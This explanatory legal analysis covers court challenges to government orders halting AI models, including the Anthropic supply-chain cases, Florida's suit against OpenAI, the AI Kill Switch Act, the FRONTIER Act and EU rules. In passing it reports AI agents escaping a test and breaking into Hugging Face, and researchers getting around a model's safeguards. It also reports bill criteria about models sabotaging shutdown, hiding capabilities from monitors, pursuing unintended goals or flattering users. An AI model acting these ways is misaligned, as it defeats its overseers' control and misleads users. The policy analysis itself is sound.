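Katsas and Rao upheld the designation. Katsas found "ample support" for it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block military tasks the contract allowed. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and didn't question the company's good intentions. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

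Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The statutes explain much of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain requests doesn't fit the term "adversary" well, but it does shape the model's design, so it can more plausibly fall under section 4713. ETV Bharat reported that the D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

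The judges also focused on different stages of Claude's development and use. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with the model after delivery, which the evidence showed it couldn't, while Katsas focused on what the company put into the model beforehand, including in the updates the department relied on. A halt order could produce the same disagreement if the developer showed that nobody could tamper with the training run from outside, but the agency was worried about what the model was learning in training.

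The D.C. Circuit case involved only the designation covering the department's own supply chain, while Anthropic's California case also challenged much broader measures. No statute supported Hegseth's ban on private companies doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and the president's order applied to agencies with no military role. An agency that wants its halt order to survive should therefore keep it narrow and avoid, for example, banning other companies from working with the developer.

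The courts gave different weight to military need. Lin found the measures far too broad for the stated danger. The D.C. Circuit's April panel was reluctant to question the department's choice of supplier during a conflict, whether or not its reasons were good. An agency halting a domestic training run couldn't easily claim such deference unless the run was for the military.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling is probably the better guide for most halt orders. A statute on dangerous models would almost certainly depend on what a model can do rather than on its developer's intentions, so a careful and honest developer could lose for the same reason Anthropic did.

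### Where the Anthropic appeals stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the case summary. Until a court rules otherwise, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude, and contractors can still use it for other customers.

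The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on April 2. Three weeks later it asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, and the court agreed. The government has 21 days after the D.C. case is resolved to tell the Ninth Circuit how it wants to proceed. Because the rehearing request is still pending, the parties could disagree about whether the case has been resolved.

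This appeal may matter less now, because a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction. The government would need to appeal the August judgment separately to overturn it, and had 60 days, until October 26, to do so. The case summary for the Northern District of California, last updated on October 19, mentions only the earlier appeal.

### Two losses for xAI

xAI's cases show how a developer can fail without any claim of national security on the other side. California requires companies that offer generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI sued in late December 2025, a few days before the law took effect, and argued that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction. He thought xAI had described the value of training data in general without showing that its own datasets were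 unusual.

A developer fighting a halt order should specify which secrets it wants protected, because a judge can't protect something the company hasn't identified. xAI was vague about its secrets, which is natural in a public filing, but it could have filed the details under seal.

In Minnesota, xAI sued over a new state law only three days before it took effect, then asked for a temporary restraining order. The judge refused because of the delay. Legislatures usually publish laws months before they take effect, so a company that waits until the last week to sue is largely responsible for the urgency.

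A halt order that takes effect as soon as it is served gives a developer no opportunity to delay suing. But the Minnesota ruling would matter if an agency announced in September that a limit on training would start in December. A developer that spent the fall lobbying and then sued over Thanksgiving weekend would have trouble explaining why a judge should treat its request as an emergency.

### Florida's attempt to stop OpenAI

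On September 28, 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing any new model until a third party had approved its safeguards. The injunction would be a halt order broader than anything Commerce asked of Anthropic in June.

State attorneys general usually bring cases about harmful products under consumer protection law. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act lets the state seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it or is likely to. A state can also ask a court to stop a public nuisance, roughly an activity that endangers or interferes with the public. Neither law was written as a permit system for research, and OpenAI would argue that the attorney general is asking a judge to create such a system with the third party as regulator.

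Florida courts grant a temporary injunction if the plaintiff shows four things:

- a substantial likelihood of success on the merits
- a likelihood of irreparable harm
- no adequate legal remedy, such as damages
- that an injunction would serve the public interest

This test looks much like the federal one, but Florida appeals courts have often presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce the law, and the judge can excuse the state from posting a bond. OpenAI would therefore do better to challenge the state's legal claim and the breadth of the remedy.

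The remedy seems especially vulnerable to challenge. If Florida's complaint is that ChatGPT harms its current users, stopping OpenAI's next model does nothing for them. An order to change the current product would address the harm more directly. Florida could reply that OpenAI will build the next model the same way and release it to the same people, but it would need evidence about models that don't exist yet.

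In a comparable dispute over genetic engineering, a federal judge in 1984 stopped University of California scientists from releasing modified bacteria in a field because the government hadn't properly studied the environmental risks. He also barred the National Institutes of Health from approving similar experiments by anyone else. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on the California experiment but lifted the broader one. A Florida judge might similarly stop a particular OpenAI model with a documented problem but refuse to stop every model the company might build.

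The judge would also have to write an order that engineers could follow. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. "New model" could mean a training run costing billions of dollars or a small bug fix. "Approved safeguards" would be unclear unless the order specified who had to approve them and by what standard.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models days before Florida filed its request, which complicates Florida's claim of an emergency. OpenAI can argue that no danger is imminent, and Florida can answer that OpenAI could resume training at any time. Courts are generally wary of companies that stop doing something only once they are in trouble, so although the pause helps OpenAI, it probably doesn't end the case.

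### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI would probably argue that the injunction is a prior restraint on speech. Like a developer challenging a federal halt order, it would face doubts about whether training is speech. Its argument would be stronger if the third party could reject a model for its answers about politics or religion.

Interstate commerce may provide a better defense, because the Constitution limits a state's power to control business in other states and OpenAI does most of its development outside Florida. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a law is invalid just because it changes how out-of-state companies work.

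OpenAI could point out that California regulated only pork sold in California. A Florida rule about which models OpenAI may offer to Floridians would be similar. But a ban on developing models anywhere would directly control engineers in San Francisco and data centers in Texas, even if OpenAI never released the model in Florida. That difference is large enough to give OpenAI a good chance of at least narrowing the injunction.

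Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, looks weaker. Congress hasn't passed a general law on developing AI models, and an executive order favoring a light national policy can't by itself override a state's consumer protection law. OpenAI might rely on Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects internet services from state claims over content that someone else provided. But a chatbot composes its own answers, so a judge may well decide that OpenAI provided the content. Section 230 also applies less clearly to a claim about how OpenAI trains its models than to a claim about a particular answer.

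### How OpenAI could get a stay

OpenAI would probably have to make these arguments in Florida's courts. A defendant can often move a case to federal court if the two sides are citizens of different states, but a state isn't a citizen for this purpose, and a defense based on federal law isn't grounds for a move either. OpenAI could file its own federal lawsuit, but under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later rulings, federal judges usually refuse to interfere with a state's pending enforcement case.

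The loser can appeal the trial judge's decision immediately, because Florida allows early appeals from orders granting or refusing injunctions. If OpenAI lost, it would first ask the trial judge for a stay and, if the judge refused, ask the appeals court to review that decision. It would have to obey the injunction in the meantime.

The state gets better treatment because when Florida's government appeals a ruling in a civil case, an automatic stay normally suspends the ruling, although a judge can lift the stay. If the judge halted OpenAI's training, then reversed her order two weeks later and the state appealed, the automatic stay could keep the halt in force until OpenAI persuaded a court to lift the stay.

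OpenAI's last resort would be the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1977 an Illinois court barred a Nazi group from marching in Skokie, and the state's higher courts refused to stay the order or hear a quick appeal. The Supreme Court held that a state that restrains speech in this way must either provide immediate appellate review or grant a stay. OpenAI could ask for the same treatment, but only if it first persuaded the justices that a training run deserves the same First Amendment protection as a march.

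## What do laws written for AI say about halt orders and their review?

The main AI bills in Congress would give halt orders a firmer legal basis, but they wouldn't necessarily get developers a court hearing sooner. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shut down models already in use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department stop a training run, and would keep almost every challenge out of court for up to 45 days. Congress had passed neither by the start of December 2026. An existing European Union law lets regulators take a model off the EU market, but it doesn't clearly let them stop the training of a new one.

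### Who could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of incident count:

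- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

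None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for a model's flaws) or other structured testing.

The last category could be very wide. A chatbot that has learned to flatter people instead of answering them accurately is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so DHS would have trouble defending a full shutdown over flattery. The bill sets no standard of evidence. It requires the Secretary to report the determination to Congress, but not to give the developer written reasons.

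DHS could order the developer to stop the model from answering queries, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The developer would also have to preserve the weights and usage records. The order would have no expiry date.

A developer served at 5 p.m. on Friday would have until 5 p.m. on Sunday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't provide for a hearing on the order before the case reaches court, and it sets no deadline for the judges and no test for a stay. The judges would probably apply the usual *Nken* factors, because the bill doesn't exclude the APA.

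Under the rule repeated in *Darby*, asking for reconsideration might delay a lawsuit, but the bill makes the request optional, so a developer in a hurry could skip it.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing on the penalty. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

### Whether the bill reaches training

The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't let DHS stop the training run in the Friday example, because a model on day 60 of its training has no customers and no revenue. The Act covers a company only if outsiders can use its system, the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year, and the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million.

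Read literally, the revenue test would exclude even a model like Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. DHS could argue that the test covers a whole product line. It could also change the definition by rule, since the bill requires it to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The government's best argument that an order could cover training is that an order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that DHS could order others. If a deployed model went rogue, DHS might tell the developer to stop training its successor too. But a court looking for clear authorization from Congress would probably want more than that. Lieu has also presented the bill as one that wouldn't prevent companies from developing models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

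### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors argue that no law requires developers to keep a working off switch and that officials need a clear power to use one. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. The complaint is fair, because with an express power over deployed models, the government wouldn't have to argue that typing a question into a chatbot is an export.

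The same announcement names two incidents that the bill is meant to address, but the bill might not have covered either. In the Anthropic case, researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported any of the four covered incidents. The sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text an incident must already have happened.

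The other was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Supporters could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. That answer addresses the exclusion for tests, but not the requirement that outsiders can use the system.

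In *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona doubts that anyone could shut down a system that has escaped its constraints. Speed would matter then, but developers would have 15 days to report an incident to DHS. Moran has separately proposed a seven-day deadline for reports to Commerce, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed that Lieu's office reposted.

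The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3, and House Democrats have just elected him to their fourth-highest post. He has some Republican support beyond Moran. In October, Representative Brett Guthrie backed a kill switch but opposed a moratorium on development because he thinks China wouldn't stop.

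If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control. Lau and colleagues report Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto the bill. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

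### The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary review

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, matters more to a developer in the middle of a training run because it would expressly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development. That express power would remove most of the major questions argument.

The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

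"Imminent" may be a weaker limit than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which perhaps requires only the risk, not the harm, to be near. Commerce could say that a training run presents a risk today even if nobody would get hurt until next year. The developer would reply that almost any risk is "present" in that sense, so this reading would make "imminent" meaningless.

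Others worry that the power is too narrow. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that developers would have to report incidents that caused no harm, such as losing control of a model, but the government could act only on large dangers.

Commerce could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. It would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless it explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would bind the developer as soon as Commerce served it and would last at most 45 days.

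The developer would have 10 days to apply for a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the application. These terms are better for the developer than those in the AI Kill Switch Act. Commerce would have to show the developer everything it had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. To continue the halt, Commerce would then need a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it on fresh findings.

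However, no court could suspend a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, was unconstitutional. In the Friday example, a developer that applied for a hearing on Saturday might wait until day 31 for a decision. If it won, the order would lapse by day 38 and the run would finish on day 78 instead of day 40. If it lost, it could go to court only after Commerce issued the final order.

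Commerce could also let a provisional order run for 45 days and never issue a final one. The halt would then last longer than the 40 days of training left, and no court would have reviewed Commerce's evidence. Commerce could issue a second order only if the facts were materially different.

The constitutional exception may not cover a claim like Anthropic's, that officials punished it for criticizing them, because that claim challenges one order, not the statute. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. A judge might rely on that case to hear a retaliation claim early, though the bill's wording is fairly clear.

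Challenges to a final order would go to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit. The judge could stay the order only after determining that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This would make early relief harder to get, because a developer normally needs to show only that it will probably win. The bill sets no deadline for the ruling.

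Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would also cover later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs or weights, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving the work to a new model.

### Closing off other routes

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists this limit alongside the developer's right to a hearing. The limit would protect developers because Commerce couldn't go back to using export law whenever it found the new procedure inconvenient. But officials might avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which was one basis for the June directive.

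The provision could also complicate enforcement of the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that DHS had no power to act on a catastrophic danger, because the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to section 8. DHS would reply that it was responding to a past incident, not an imminent risk. The developer's lawyers could spend a week arguing that question while the model was offline.

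Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter safety laws. New bill text had not appeared a week later.

### Bills that would stop release, or everything

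The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would add a government review before each release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to deploy the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The review would delay release but wouldn't stop a training run.

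Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. According to their summary, as quoted by WLRN, the ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". If Congress imposed a ban directly, a developer would have no agency decision to challenge as badly reasoned and would have to argue that the ban was unconstitutional or didn't cover its model. The second argument could be quite good, because people disagree about whether current models already match human performance.

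### The European Union's power over models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger across the EU. Under the act's timetable, these powers apply from August 2, 2026.

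The article uses the term "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards.

Article 93 doesn't expressly empower the Commission to stop training. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market, so the Commission couldn't halt the Friday developer's run even if the data center were in France.

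It is less clear whether the Commission's powers cover further training of a model already on sale. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, and providers of the most capable models have to manage serious risks throughout that cycle. The Commission could therefore argue that reducing a risk includes changing how the provider trains the next version. Claiming the power to stop training altogether would be much bolder. In practice, the threat of losing the European market might be enough to make a company pause training.

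### Getting an EU measure suspended

A provider can challenge a binding Commission measure in the EU's General Court within two months. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the lawsuit doesn't suspend the measure. The provider has to ask the court's president for interim relief and satisfy three conditions:

- **A prima facie case:** the provider has a serious legal argument, even if the court may reject it later.
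- **Urgency:** the provider will suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
- **Balance of interests:** the provider's need for relief outweighs the reasons for applying the measure immediately.

The first condition is easier to meet than the American requirement of likely success, but the second is often harder. EU courts can order the Commission to pay damages, so they rarely treat financial losses as irreparable unless the company might not survive or would permanently lose much of its market share. In the United States, as the Anthropic cases show, losses may count as irreparable because the government won't have to pay for them.

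ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, failed to win a suspension because it did not show urgency. On September 5, 2023, the Commission designated it a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. ByteDance sued on November 16 and separately asked for the suspension, before its new duties started in March 2024. It argued that without one, it would have to disclose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users.

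The president refused interim relief on February 9, 2024, 85 days after ByteDance sued. He found that the company hadn't shown that disclosure was a real risk or that it would cause serious and irreparable harm. On July 17 the General Court dismissed the whole case. Eight months is quick for a final judgment, but the Friday developer couldn't wait even the 85 days that the ruling on interim relief took.

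An AI company ordered to withdraw its main product would have a more obvious injury than ByteDance did. But a global company that lost only its European sales for a few months would probably survive, so the president might still find no urgency.

It could also lose on the third condition, as Amazon did. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. Six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that ruling. He accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the law's aim of making online platforms safer. A court would probably give at least as much weight to a documented danger from an AI model.

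The president can provisionally suspend a measure before the Commission has answered, much like a temporary restraining order. This would be a provider's best hope of relief within days.

### Drafting choices that decide speed

The trigger for a halt order affects when the government can act and how long the argument in court will take. If the law requires a past incident, the judge can check logs, and the developer is safer from a halt based on a mistaken forecast. But the order can't protect the public from the first incident, which is a serious drawback if that incident might be a catastrophe. A trigger based on risk lets officials act earlier, but judges then have to compare predictions. Congress could instead name particular test results, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. These would be quick to verify, though the list would soon need updating.

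An expiry date on a halt order helps the developer plan and forces officials to look at the evidence again. The public may lose protection if the order expires before investigators finish, so it seems sensible to let officials renew it on new findings. A short order can also hurt the developer, because a 45-day halt may end before a judge rules, and the government would then ask the court to dismiss the case as moot. A statute could require the court to decide anyway, which would at least discourage a second order with the same defect.

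The deadline for internal review matters less if a department reviews its own order, as it would under both main bills. Congress could use a separate reviewer, as it has for aviation emergencies, and keep the order in force for the few days the review takes. The developer would get an independent opinion within a week, and the public would give up very little. Congress also has to decide what happens when the reviewer misses the deadline. The model stays off under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the developer may release it under the American AI Security Act, so the public bears the risk that the agency is understaffed.

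Naming one court prevents arguments about where to sue, but a San Francisco developer would lose the chance to use the Ninth Circuit's looser test. A district judge may rule faster than an appeals court, as happened in Anthropic's two cases. Sending the case straight to an appeals court removes one round of possible reversal, which helps whichever side wins first. A deadline for the ruling, which neither bill has, would probably save more time than either choice of court. The risk to the public is that a deadline would make judges decide technical questions before they understood them.

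Congress could keep the usual four-factor test for a stay, require proof that the order is unlawful, or ban early relief as it did for dangerous mines. The two stricter options protect the public if a judge underestimates the danger, but a developer can lose an entire run to an order that a court later throws out. As a middle course, Congress could require judges to impose conditions whenever they suspend an order. Section 705 of the APA allows such conditions but doesn't require them.

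The size of the penalties determines whether a developer can afford to ignore a halt order while challenging it in court. At $20 million a day, finishing the last 40 days of training would cost $800 million in fines, which a company might pay for a model it expected to earn billions. Criminal penalties would be a stronger deterrent. If fines stopped accruing whenever a developer went to court, the developer could safely keep training until the judge ruled, and the public would lose most of the benefit of an order that takes effect immediately. Congress could limit the suspension of fines to good-faith disputes about what the order covers, such as whether engineers may keep testing a saved checkpoint after stopping the run.
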